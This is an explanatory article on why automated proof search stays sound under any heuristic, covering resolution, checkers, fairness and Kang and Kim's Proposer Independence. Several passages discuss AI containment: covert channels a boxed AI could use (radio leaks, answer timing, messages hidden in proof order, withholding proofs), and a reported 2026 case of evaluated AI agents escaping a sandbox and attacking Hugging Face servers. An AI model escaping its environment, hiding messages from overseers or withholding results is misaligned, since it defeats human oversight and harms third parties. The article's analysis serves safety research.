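# Soundness of automated proof search under arbitrary heuristics

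## Formal proofs, proof search and heuristics

Automated proof search uses computer programs to find proofs of logical and mathematical statements. Researchers have worked on it since the mid-1950s and now apply it to open questions in mathematics and to engineering problems such as checking that a chip design is correct.

A program that searches for a proof must repeatedly choose what to try next. The method it uses to choose is its *heuristic*. A person may have written the heuristic, or a machine may have learned it, perhaps as a neural network that nobody understands, and nothing guarantees that its choices are good. The results can still be trustworthy if a separate program, the *checker*, reads each candidate proof and rejects every faulty one. Whatever produced the candidate (a program, a network or a person) is the *prover*. This arrangement removes the need to trust the prover, though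 users must still trust the checker and the wording of the statement, among other things.

### What counts as a proof

In ordinary mathematics, a proof is an argument that convinces other mathematicians, and competent people sometimes disagree about whether an argument is convincing. A *formal system* is meant to end such disagreements. It consists of a precise language, some axioms (statements one may write down without argument) and some inference rules (which allow one to write a new statement given earlier ones), and a machine can decide whether a text in that language is a proof. A toy example has letters for sentences, the connective "if … then", and a single rule, *modus ponens*, which allows one to infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

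A formal language must rule out grammatical ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) illustrates this with the English sentence "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which has two readings, and then proves that every formula of its own language has exactly one.

A *derivation* is a finite sequence or tree of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a rule. If premises are also allowed as starting points, the three lines "A", "if A then B", "B" form a derivation of "B".

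A derivation is a pattern of symbols that one can recognise without knowing what the symbols mean. *Logical consequence*, by contrast, is defined in terms of truth. A statement follows from some premises if no interpretation makes the premises all true and the statement false. For example, "Tom is black" follows from "every cat is black" and "Tom is a cat", whatever "cat", "black" and "Tom" stand for.

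A calculus, meaning the axioms and rules of a formal system, is *sound* if every statement derivable from the premises follows from them. A rule that allowed inferring "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" would be unsound, because a burst pipe could also have wet the street. A calculus is *complete* if, conversely, every statement that follows from the premises can be derived from them. A calculus whose only rule is "from 'A and B', infer 'A'" would be sound but incomplete, because "B" also follows from "A and B" but could not be derived from it.

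Soundness matters more than completeness. An incomplete program misses some truths, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* points out, an unsound one can draw false conclusions from true information. Both terms have slightly different meanings when applied to programs. A sound checker accepts only correct derivations in the formal system it implements, and a complete search procedure eventually finds a derivation of every derivable statement.

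Finally, a formal system has *consistency* if it does not prove both a statement and its negation. An arithmetic that proved both "0 = 1" and "not 0 = 1" would be inconsistent. If a system proves both X and not-X, it can also prove any other statement Y. Assuming not-Y leaves the contradiction in place, so the usual rule for negation allows one to deny the assumption. This gives not-not-Y, from which Y follows in classical logic. Some logicians object to inferring any statement from a contradiction, but the proof systems in wide use all allow it. Even a flawless checker for an inconsistent system would therefore accept a proof of any statement, so its acceptance would be no evidence that the statement is true.

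### Checking a proof and finding one

To check a derivation, a program goes through it line by line, looks up the rule and the earlier lines that each new line cites, and compares symbols. This check does not depend on how the prover chose each line. Robinson, in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), required only that an inference rule be sound and "effective", which means that an algorithm can decide whether an alleged application of the rule really is one.

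With simple rules, the time for the check grows modestly with the length of the proof, so anyone who holds a proof can say in advance roughly how long the check will take. (Some modern systems let one step stand for a long calculation. A short text can then take a while to check, and the estimate has to count the calculation too.)

Nobody can give a comparable estimate for finding a proof. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is", suppose a formula could give an upper limit on the length of any provable statement's shortest derivation, based on the statement's length. A program could then decide whether any statement has a derivation by checking every text up to that limit. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every statement, so no such formula exists.

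Robinson gives a simple example of a search that never ends. A program looks for a contradiction between two statements: 0 is a natural number, and the successor of any natural number is a natural number. There is no contradiction, but the straightforward procedure keeps deriving that 1 is a natural number, then 2, then 3, and so on. Robinson adds a principle for detecting this pattern and halting the search. But by Church's theorem, every correct procedure runs forever on some inputs, however many such principles its designers add.

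Even when a short proof exists, the number of candidates can make it hard to find. In a simplified example, a search starts with four lines, and any two different lines combine to give exactly one new line. There are then 10 derivations at most one step deep, counting the four original lines and their six combinations. The total rises to 49 at two steps, 1,180 at three, 695,614 at four, and about 242 billion at five, with each count roughly half the square of the one before. A derivation five steps deep applies the rule at most 31 times, so a checker can approve it with at most 31 comparisons, but a program working blindly through the list might examine billions of others first.

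### Resolution and refutation

A good deal of automated proof search uses one rule or its close relatives. The *resolution* rule, in its simplest form, belongs to propositional logic, the logic of whole sentences joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not":

> From "A or P" and "B or not P", infer "A or B".

The rule is sound because A or B must be true whenever "A or P" and "B or not P" are both true. If P is true, "B or not P" can only be true because B is. If P is false, "A or P" can only be true because A is. Logicians call a list of alternatives joined by "or" a *clause*. When the two clauses are just "P" and "not P", the rule leaves the contradiction, an empty clause, which cannot be true because it has no alternatives.

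Programs mostly use the rule for *refutation*. To prove a statement, they add its negation to the premises and try to derive a contradiction. The following seven-line example is adapted from one by Harvey Mudd College, with an imaginary factory in place of the letters.

1. The pump failed or the valve stuck. (premise)
2. The pump did not fail or the alarm rang. (premise)
3. The alarm did not ring. (premise)
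4. The valve did not stick. (negation of the conclusion)
5. The valve stuck or the alarm rang. (from 1 and 2)
6. The alarm rang. (from 4 and 5)
7. Contradiction. (from 3 and 6)

The three premises cannot all be true while the valve is free, so they entail that it stuck.

Robinson devised a version of the rule for first-order logic, where clauses contain variables. The program looks for the most general substitution that makes parts of two clauses match, a process called *unification*, and resolves the clauses in the same step. Traditional logic had kept each step small enough for a person to grasp "in a single intellectual act". Robinson saw no reason to keep that limit when a machine was carrying out the steps. No other inference rule is needed, since repeated resolution eventually produces a contradiction from any finite set of clauses that cannot all be true.

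One of Robinson's examples has a three-line refutation, consisting of the two starting clauses and the contradiction. Earlier procedures replaced variables with concrete expressions, simplest first, and would have had to generate more than 10^60 expressions to reach the ones this example needs.

Resolution does not specify which two clauses to combine next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy solves one problem in two ways. The problem is to show that something is R, given that everything is P or Q, every P is R and every Q is R. Combining every available pair, round after round, takes 21 lines to reach the contradiction and derives the same clause six times along the way. *Linear resolution*, a strategy that always uses the most recently derived clause, takes eight lines, four of which are the starting clauses. Both refutations are correct, and a later section proves that the order of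 steps cannot make a refutation incorrect. A strategy can, however, lose completeness. Unit resolution, which requires one of the two clauses to contain a single alternative, is fast but misses some proofs altogether.

### Heuristics, from the Logic Theorist to language models

The Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, is usually counted as the first program to search for proofs heuristically. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) describes it. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

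The Logic Theorist mostly worked backwards. Given a goal B, it looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would become B under a suitable substitution. Failing that, it looked for one of the form "if A then B" and made A its new goal. An alternative was to generate every derivation in order of length until the right one turned up, which Newell, Shaw and Simon called the British Museum algorithm. That method is complete, but too slow to be useful for any but the easiest theorems. The Logic Theorist gave up completeness to find some proofs in a reasonable time. Its designers were as interested in problem-solving as in logic, and *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) presents the program's runs as data on how anyone solves a difficult problem.

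Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which ran at IBM at the end of the 1950s, also worked backwards but had a better way of discarding bad subgoals. To show that two segments are equal, for instance, it might try to show that they are matching sides of congruent triangles. There could be many pairs of triangles to choose from, and most of the resulting subgoals were hopeless. The program therefore had a diagram of the problem, stored as coordinates, and discarded any subgoal that was false in the diagram.

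This is logically justified because an accurate diagram is a situation in which the premises are true, and a statement that is false there cannot follow from them. If the coordinates were slightly off, the program might discard a subgoal it needed and miss a proof. It would not prove anything false, because any subgoal it kept still needed a proof. The program produced more than fifty proofs in its first years, some for problems that would have troubled an average high-school student.

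In current provers, a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, often makes the guesses. The model receives the current goal and writes a next step, or an entire proof, in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which then runs the text. If a step works, it leaves new and hopefully easier goals. If it fails, the proof assistant returns an error message and the model tries something else.

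A language model can generate a great many proof strategies that may fail, and proof systems have been built to handle such failures since the 1970s. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon recounts how Robin Milner's group in Edinburgh wrote proof strategies, which Milner called *tactics*, as small programs. The group expected tactics to fail when applied to the wrong goal, so it built exception handling into the programming language.

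Combining AI with Lean has been successful. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* reports that Harmonic, a company whose AI relies on Lean, won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after a Google system using Lean had finished one point short. In early 2026, a 23-year-old working with ChatGPT and Lean solved Erdős Problem 1196, which had been open for 60 years, in a little over 80 minutes of computing time.

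A patient reader could follow the methods of the Logic Theorist in 1956 and work out why it tried a given step, but nobody can do that for a large language model in 2026. Checking the finished derivation doesn't require such an explanation in either case.

### The systems

In a proof assistant, a person or another program builds a formal proof, and a small component called the kernel determines whether it is accepted. SAT solvers, SMT solvers and first-order provers search automatically.

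- Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is the proof assistant that mathematicians have taken up most widely.
- Rocq, which went by the name Coq until 2025, comes from France and can also extract working programs from formal developments.
- Isabelle is a proof assistant that supports several logics, though most people use it for higher-order logic, in which "for all" can range over properties and functions as well as objects.
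- HOL Light is a compact relative of HOL, the proof assistant that Mike Gordon developed in the 1980s to reason about hardware.
- SAT solvers take a propositional formula and determine whether any assignment of true and false to its letters makes it true.
- SMT solvers do the same for formulas that also involve numbers, arrays and other kinds of data.
- First-order provers look for derivations in first-order logic or a part of it; one of them, William McCune's EQP, settled in the 1990s whether all Robbins algebras are Boolean, a question that had defeated Alfred Tarski and many of his students.

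## Predicting a search and guaranteeing its results

One can ask what a proof search will try next, and one can ask whether it could ever report something false. When a large neural network guides the search, nobody can answer the first question in any detail. The second has an answer before the search even starts, provided that a checker reads every result:

> For every prover, every candidate p and every statement S, if the checker accepts p as a proof of S, then S is true.

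The guarantee depends on two assumptions, that the checker is sound and that the formal system has true axioms and sound rules. Neither assumption concerns how p was produced, so replacing the prover with any other does not affect the guarantee.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, prove a closely related result for any loop in which one component proposes candidates and another checks them. (A Σ1 statement is true when something passes a mechanical check, and a Π1 statement is true when everything does.) The loop tries a limited number of candidates for each statement. It returns "yes" as soon as one passes and "no" if none does. A "yes" always means that the statement has a derivation, because the candidate that passed is one.

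A "no" guarantees much less. By Church's theorem, no algorithm decides which statements are provable, and Kang and Kim deduce that the loop must return "no" for infinitely many provable statements. If it made only finitely many such mistakes, a programmer could list them in a table for the program to check first, and the corrected program would decide provability, which Church's theorem rules out. A better prover finds more proofs within the budget, but no prover or budget can make every "no" correct.

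### The argument from unpredictability

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person. Someone who could predict them could also make them, and would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise. The proof concerns exact prediction of specific actions. Yampolskiy allows that people can do better than chance and can often foresee an overall result without knowing the steps. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI, restricts the same idea to prediction "without machine aid". This restriction is sensible because anyone with a copy of a deterministic program can predict what the original will do by running the copy.

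Suppose that the system really is unpredictable. An argument against any guarantee might then go as follows:

1. Nobody can predict what the system will output.
2. To guarantee something about an output, one must be able to predict it.
3. So nobody can guarantee anything about the system's output.

A user can know that every proof the checker accepts is valid without being able to predict which proof a search will produce. Similarly, if a stranger picks a whole number and doubles it, we can't predict the result without knowing the number, but we know it will be even because doubling any whole number gives an even number.

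Yampolskiy does not state premise 2 in these words, but needs something like it to conclude that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". The conclusion could still be right for other reasons. Yampolskiy is writing about systems that act in the world, and nobody has a checker that recognises every harmful act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) also denies that anyone can have complete certainty, but for two reasons that don't depend on whether anyone can predict the system. The formal specification may leave out something people care about, and the proof may contain an error.

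### The argument from Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy also quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that Turing and Church showed that it is impossible to ensure an algorithm has certain properties without running it. Such claims usually rest on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends on what the program computes, not on how its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

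Rahwan and Cebrian also co-wrote *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), which applies the theorem to AI safety. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, illustrates the reasoning with a two-line program. The first line runs some other program, and the second calls an unsafe function. If the other program is itself harmless, the unsafe call happens if and only if that program stops. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will do something unsafe could therefore always tell whether a program will stop, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

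(Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem is about the function a program computes, and an unsafe act along the way need not be part of that function. Kang and Kim therefore argue directly from Turing's result. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a trait such as being "contained" or "moral" is decidable.)

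Applied to a single system, the argument is this:

1. No program can decide, for every program, whether it is safe.
2. This system is a program.
3. So nobody can establish that this system is safe.

The premises here are acceptable, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Premise 1 rules out a single method that works for all programs, but someone may still be able to find a proof for the program at hand. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure settles every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

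According to Kang and Kim, such a proof usually relies on an *invariant*, a property of the program's state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. One can establish all three conditions from the code without running it. Together they cover every input and any number of steps, which no finite series of test runs could do. The method can fail, because some safe programs have no safety proof in a given formal system. Kang and Kim recommend that engineers design a system to have a proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) gives the same advice about AI models.

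*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* replies that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, and then a guarantee for that one system would require a guarantee for all programs. CSER answers that engineers could build the system not to run arbitrary programs. A proof search doesn't need even that restriction. Engineers can let it run any program X, pass X's results to a checker, and print only the results the checker accepts. Nobody has a method for telling, for every X, whether the combined program will ever print anything, because X may run forever. But the combined program will never print a statement that lacks a derivation, provided that X has no other way to print and cannot alter the checker. The invariant is that every statement printed so far has passed the checker. This holds at the start, when the program has printed nothing, and it continues to hold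 because the only instruction that prints comes after an acceptance.

The same construction works for systems that modify themselves. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that a fixed system can be verified at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next self-modification. This is a serious difficulty for safety proofs that depend on the system's internals. A guarantee that holds for every prover also holds for any modified version of the prover, so its owners can retrain it every night without a new proof, as long as they prevent it from altering the checker.

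### Coin flips, deceit and chess

A prover that writes each candidate proof by tossing a coin for every bit is as unpredictable as possible and nearly useless. If the only acceptable proof is 1,000 bits long, the prover will produce it on average once in about 10^301 attempts. But if the checker does accept a candidate, that proof is as valid as one written by a mathematician.

Suppose somebody builds a prover to get a false statement accepted, and it has the checker's source code and can submit billions of candidates. If the checker is sound and the axioms are true, the checker will not accept any text as a proof of a false statement. But a hostile prover tests these assumptions harder than random search does, because it would look for bugs in the checker that randomly generated candidates would hardly ever hit.

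IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, though its programmers could not foresee its moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the programmers had to give up predicting the moves because they were not world champions themselves, and a table of the moves they thought best would not have beaten one. They were still justifiably confident that the program's moves would tend to steer the game towards a win.

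Eliezer Yudkowsky has written several times about this combination of unpredictable steps and a predictable result. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a local friend drives a visitor through an unfamiliar city to the airport. The visitor cannot predict the turn at any intersection but confidently predicts that they will reach the airport. *Vingean uncertainty* compares the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

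This kind of confidence depends on knowing how the system works internally. The visitor has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the city. The prediction would be worthless if the driver had other plans. Even full knowledge of the system's internals would not guarantee the result. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) says that inspecting Deep Blue could not have shown that it would beat Kasparov, only perhaps that it was searching for winning positions. Deep Blue did lose a match to Kasparov in 1996.

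The guarantee that a checked proof is valid is like a guarantee that every move in a chess game is legal. If a referee program rejects every illegal move, no game will contain one, whether the players are brilliant, random or trying to cheat. Expecting a strong prover to find a proof is more like expecting Deep Blue to win.

### Four conditions

In a mailing-list comment of September 2005, which MIRI reprints, Yudkowsky discussed proofs that a computer processor's design is correct. No known algorithm could find such a proof unaided within the age of the universe, Yudkowsky wrote, but people can choose the intermediate results and a machine can verify the whole proof. Yudkowsky acknowledged that such a proof is not certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent, but argued that if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten because there are "no independent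 sources of failure."

Informal arguments are not like this. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, an argument of ten steps is sound about 99% of the time. One of ten thousand steps is sound about once in 22,000. A formal proof of either length depends on the same few conditions. (In practice a longer proof gives a buggy checker more opportunities to go wrong, so the claim holds exactly only for a sound one.) Kang and Kim list four conditions:

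1. **The checker is sound.** Checkers are programs and can have bugs; the developers of Lean fixed several in its kernel in 2026.
2. **The axioms are true, or at least consistent.** Consistency is enough for statements that a single checkable counterexample would refute.
3. **The formal statement means what its authors intended.** In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that nobody could break a certain encryption system without being able to factor a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, which Rabin's formal definition of an attack had left out.
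4. **Any model of a real system fits that system.** In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated environment through its package registry. The testers had treated the registry as a channel for fetching software, but it could also be made to send requests of its own. A safety proof based on the testers' picture would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

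The first three conditions apply to both pure mathematics and engineering. The fourth applies only when somebody uses a theorem to draw a conclusion about a physical or deployed system, because only then is there a system for the theorem to fit.

Thousands of proofs can share one checker and one set of axioms, so people can scrutinize a few components closely and reuse the result. This is much of the practical benefit of proofs, since each new program would otherwise need its own tests, which leave some inputs untested. However, a fault in a shared component puts every proof that relies on it in doubt. People also need to check for each deployment that the model fits the system, and Kang and Kim point out that attackers will be testing that fit too.

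### What the guarantee leaves free

Even when all four conditions hold, they guarantee only that the accepted statement is true. A prover that may choose its own theorems can spend a year on trivial ones, or prove only those that serve somebody's purpose. It can also hide a message in its choice among valid proofs. For example, ten lemmas that do not depend on one another can be presented in 3,628,800 orders, so the choice of order could carry about 21 bits.

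The guarantee also doesn't limit how long the search takes, how many resources it uses, or what else the prover's computer does in the meantime, because the checker is applied only to a finished candidate. The agents that escaped in July 2026 were working on tasks with a mechanical check for success. About 700 of them went on to attack the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

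Yudkowsky's "Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle" is an attempt to remove nearly all of these freedoms. It comes at the end of an imaginary conversation in which Alice proposes increasingly confined versions of an AI that only answers questions, and Bob finds a way around each one. For example, the AI might leak radio signals from its sealed chamber or convey information through the timing of its answers. In Alice's final version, people choose the theorems in advance, and the AI writes proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms for mathematics. No human reads the proofs. They go to a verifier that outputs a single 1 or 0, after which thermite destroys it.

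Bob agrees that this might work. The people choose the theorem, and every valid proof produces the same 1, so the AI can no longer influence anyone through its choice among valid proofs. It can still turn a 1 into a 0 by withholding a proof it has found, but it cannot produce a 1 for an unprovable statement. People can therefore trust a 1 regardless of the AI's intentions, while a 0 may mean that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that it withheld one.

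Bob's remaining complaint is that the oracle is useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unresolved when Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue. Bob replies that this would hardly benefit his own field, the theory of safe AI, because most of the work there is thinking up the right theorems. Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems too. Bob objects that this would again give the AI a rich channel for influencing people, which it could use to hide a trap in the design of a future AI.

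How much that complaint matters depends on the user. A program that only tries to prove the statements it is given is of little use to a researcher who does not yet know what to prove. But a chip designer with a finished design and a written specification already knows what to prove, and may need only a trustworthy yes-or-no answer.

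## Why the order of steps cannot make a sound calculus prove a falsehood

A checker confirms that each step of a derivation obeys the rules. The check is evidence of truth only if obeying the rules guarantees a true conclusion, however the prover chose its steps. In a sound calculus it does, and the proof that it does is short.

A rule is *truth-preserving* if every interpretation that makes its inputs true also makes its output true. An interpretation fixes what the symbols mean. In propositional logic, it assigns true or false to each letter.

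> If every axiom is true in every interpretation and every rule is truth-preserving, then every line of every derivation follows from the premises.

The proof is by induction on the length of the derivation. Pick any interpretation that makes all the premises true, and suppose that the first n lines are true in it (for n = 0 there is nothing to suppose). If line n + 1 is a premise, it is true by our choice of interpretation. If it is an axiom, it is true in every interpretation. Otherwise it comes from earlier lines by a rule, and since those lines are true and the rule preserves truth, line n + 1 is true too. So every line is true in every interpretation that makes the premises true, which means that every line follows from the premises.

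The argument does not depend on how the prover chose line n + 1. The prover may choose lines at random, use a neural network or switch methods halfway. It may even delete old lines to save memory, because a line's derivation consists of that line and its ancestors, whether or not the program still stores them.

The theorem also covers refutations, which start from the premises and the negated conclusion and derive the empty clause. No interpretation makes the empty clause true, so if a derivation reaches it, no interpretation makes all the starting clauses true. The conclusion is therefore true whenever the premises are.

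### One contradiction, several routes

Take these four clauses:

1. P or Q
2. not-P or Q
3. P or not-Q
4. not-P or not-Q

There are four ways to assign true and false to P and Q, and each of them breaks exactly one clause. (Both true breaks clause 4, for instance.) So the clauses contradict one another, and resolution can show it like this:

5. Q (from 1 and 2)
6. not-Q (from 3 and 4)
7. Contradiction (from 5 and 6)

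Strictly, clauses 1 and 2 give "Q or Q", but a clause lists each alternative only once. Another prover might start elsewhere:

5. not-P (from 2 and 4)
6. Q (from 1 and 5)
7. P (from 3 and 6)
8. Contradiction (from 5 and 7)

This refutation is one step longer and just as valid.

Suppose that a bad heuristic always resolves clause 1 with clause 4. Matching P against not-P leaves "Q or not-Q", which is true in every interpretation and therefore useless. A program that repeats this step will run forever without finding the contradiction, but it will never derive anything false.

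Resolution cancels only one pair at a time. Clause 4 negates both alternatives of clause 1, but cancelling both pairs at once to reach the empty clause would be unsound, because both clauses are true when P is true and Q is false. A heuristic cannot add this double cancellation to the calculus, since it only chooses among the steps that the rules allow.

If we drop clause 4, making P and Q both true satisfies the other three. By the theorem, everything a prover derives from them is also true when P and Q are both true. The empty clause is always false, so no order of steps can derive it. Here we can also list everything that resolution derives: P, Q, "P or not-P" and "Q or not-Q". After that, every step produces a clause the prover already has.

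### What a heuristic does change

The heuristic still strongly affects how long a search takes, whether it ends and which theorems it finds. In most leading first-order provers it acts at a single point, clause selection, which Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, calls arguably the most important choice in this kind of proving.

These provers run a *given-clause loop*. They keep their clauses in an active set, which starts empty, and a passive set, which starts with all the input clauses. In each round, the prover moves one passive clause to the active set, makes every possible inference between it and the active clauses, and adds the results to the passive set. After each round, the prover has therefore made every possible inference between active clauses, and the heuristic only has to choose the next passive clause.

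On the four clauses above, a loop that always takes the oldest clause and throws away repeats reaches the contradiction in its ninth round. One that prefers clauses with fewer alternatives and breaks ties by age reaches it in its seventh. On hard problems, the order can determine whether the search finds a proof in seconds or finds none.

Provers traditionally keep one queue of clauses sorted by age and another sorted by weight (the number of symbols in a clause), and alternate between them in a fixed ratio. Suda replaced both queues in the prover Vampire with a single queue sorted by a neural network. Suda trained the network on Vampire's own successful runs, counting a clause as a good choice if it ended up in the proof. On problems outside the training set, the guided prover solved 20% more than Vampire's default strategy, with about ten seconds per problem. In the basic version of the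 experiment, the guided prover picked 5.5 times fewer clauses on average on problems that both solved, although evaluating the network took about a third of its computation.

Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, repeated the experiment on four collections of problems. On TPTP, the standard library of test problems, guidance raised the number solved from 8,511 to 10,864 out of 15,500. But a network trained on one collection usually did worse on another than no network. They suspect that the networks mostly learn quirks of how each collection encodes its problems, but they have not found a single explanation. A user with a badly matched network gets fewer proofs and waits longer for them, but those proofs are as valid as any others.

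Soundness also makes it easy to combine heuristics. Chvalovský and colleagues spent 20 days searching for useful configurations of Vampire, with and without networks, and ended up with 813, which together solved 13,247 of the TPTP problems. A proof from any one configuration settles its problem, so nobody has to decide which configurations to trust.

### Fairness

If we add the two statements about natural numbers from Robinson's endless search to the four clauses, and the heuristic picks a clause about numbers whenever the passive set contains one, the program never reaches the contradiction three steps away. Each round about numbers produces another clause about numbers, so the passive set always contains one.

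To rule this out, a search has to be *fair*. For the given-clause loop, *ProofWatch* (2018) defines fairness as choosing clauses so that "no clause is delayed forever". A queue sorted by age is fair because only finitely many clauses can be ahead of any given one. A queue sorted by a neural network's scores is not guaranteed to be fair, since the network might keep giving new clauses better scores than an old one that the proof needs.

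Fairness is harder to define when a prover also deletes clauses, as all the fast ones do. A clause is *redundant* if it follows from smaller clauses that the prover has kept. For example, once the prover has derived Q, it can delete "P or Q" and "not-P or Q". Superposition extends resolution to handle equations, and according to *Getting Saturated with Induction* (2024), provers based on it can remove redundant clauses without losing completeness. A fair prover must eventually carry out every inference between the clauses that appear at some stage and are never deleted afterwards, unless the result has become redundant.

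With that definition one can prove theorems such as this one from *Partial Redundancy in Saturation* (2025): if the search is fair, the starting clauses are contradictory if and only if the empty clause turns up at some stage. Such theorems need a new proof whenever somebody invents a new way to discard clauses. *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses* (2026) allows any fair strategy. Completeness was already well known for a very similar method. The paper's method also discards some facts as redundant, and it turned out to be complete too, which was not obvious in advance. But some ways of discarding clauses do lose completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deleting every clause that is a special case of another can make resolution incomplete unless the deletion is restricted.

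Any heuristic can be made part of a complete search by *interleaving*. Suppose that a prover writes whole candidate proofs. On odd turns, the checker gets the heuristic's next candidate, and on even turns it gets the next text from a fixed list of all possible texts, shortest first. Every proof is somewhere on that list, so if the statement has a proof, the search finds one. The price is about a factor of two. If the heuristic alone would have succeeded with its 1,000th candidate, the combined search succeeds by its 1,999th. Giving the list only every tenth turn brings that down to the 1,111th, at the cost of a slower march through the list. (If some candidates take much longer to check than others, the two halves should share time equally instead of taking turns.)

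In practice this helps very little, because the fixed list works like the British Museum algorithm and is just as slow. Interleaving works better inside a given-clause loop, where alternating with the age queue is a decent heuristic in itself. The factor of two is no longer exact there, because each extra clause is also used in later inferences.

Some calculi don't need fairness when the formulas contain no quantifiers ("for all" or "there is"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of these, the sequent calculus, which Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s. A program can run it backwards from the goal, breaking formulas into smaller ones. Without quantifiers, a program that keeps applying the rules in any order will find a proof if there is one. With quantifiers, the designer has to make sure every rule is eventually applied.

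### "Proved" and "not proved"

The soundness of the rules is enough to justify a prover's report of a contradiction. A report that the clauses are *satisfiable* (that some interpretation makes them all true), or that a statement has no proof, depends on much more. *Equational Theorem Proving for Clauses over Strings* (2023) shows the difference within a single proof, which needs only one sentence about soundness to show that an empty clause means a contradiction. For the converse, the proof uses all the clauses that remain at the end of a fair search to build an interpretation in which the starting clauses are true.

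The four clauses show how easily a program can wrongly report "satisfiable" even when all its inferences are valid. Unit resolution cannot take a step on them, because none has only one alternative. A program that used it and reported "satisfiable" when it ran out of steps would be wrong immediately. A program that did not merge "Q or Q" into Q would make the same error later. Resolving two clauses with two alternatives each would always leave two alternatives, so the program would never reach the empty clause and would eventually run out of new clauses.

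A program can also be wrong because it discarded a clause. If it deletes clause 4 to save time, it will search the remaining three, find no contradiction and report that they are satisfiable, which is true but doesn't answer the user's question about all four.

Real provers take this risk on purpose. Vampire's default strategy includes what Suda describes as preemptive removal of clauses. The program estimates how fast it is working and discards clauses that it probably won't reach before the time limit. When Chvalovský and colleagues had a program assemble five complementary configurations, none of the five used a complete method for selecting which part of a clause to work on. The best of them solved 9,265 problems, against 8,574 for the default. Giving up completeness to find more proofs in twelve seconds makes sense for someone who wants proofs, but if such a prover runs out of clauses,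 it can only report that it gave up.

A program can sometimes give evidence for a "satisfiable" answer. For clauses 1 to 3, it can print "P true, Q true", which anyone can check without knowing how the search went. In first-order logic, not every unprovable statement has finite, checkable evidence that it is unprovable. If each did, a program could alternate between searching for that evidence and searching for a proof, and it would always find one or the other. The program would then decide provability, which Church showed to be impossible.

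### Proposer Independence

Kang and Kim combine the guarantee from the previous section with these limits in a proposition they call Proposer Independence. It extends the result about their loop of prover and checker to any question of the form "is there a w that passes this check?", provided the check always finishes. In proof search, w is a candidate proof. The proposition also covers a loop without a budget, which runs until a candidate passes. It has four parts.

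- (a) With a budget, the loop always gives an answer. Without one, it may run forever.
- (b) Every "yes" is correct, and the candidate that passed proves it.
- (c) If no algorithm decides the question in general, then the loop with a budget wrongly answers "no" infinitely often.
- (d) If the prover eventually suggests every possible candidate, the loop without a budget answers "yes" whenever that is correct and otherwise never stops.

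Kang and Kim assume that the prover is a program that always produces a next candidate, but part (b) holds even for a prover that crashes or makes random choices. Part (c), which the previous section proved for provability, does not hold when it is known in advance how far the search has to go. For example, two letters give only 16 different clauses, so a "no" from a prover that tries every combination of them is reliable, but the question was already decidable in that case. Interleaving a full list of candidates with a prover's own makes any prover meet the condition in part (d).

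Kang and Kim use the proposition to compare mathematics with computer security. A single *witness* is enough to show that a statement has a proof (the proof itself) or that a program has an exploit (an input that makes it do something it must never do). A mathematician hopes the witness exists, while someone defending a computer system hopes it doesn't. No list of passed tests can establish that no exploit exists, because that is a claim about every input.

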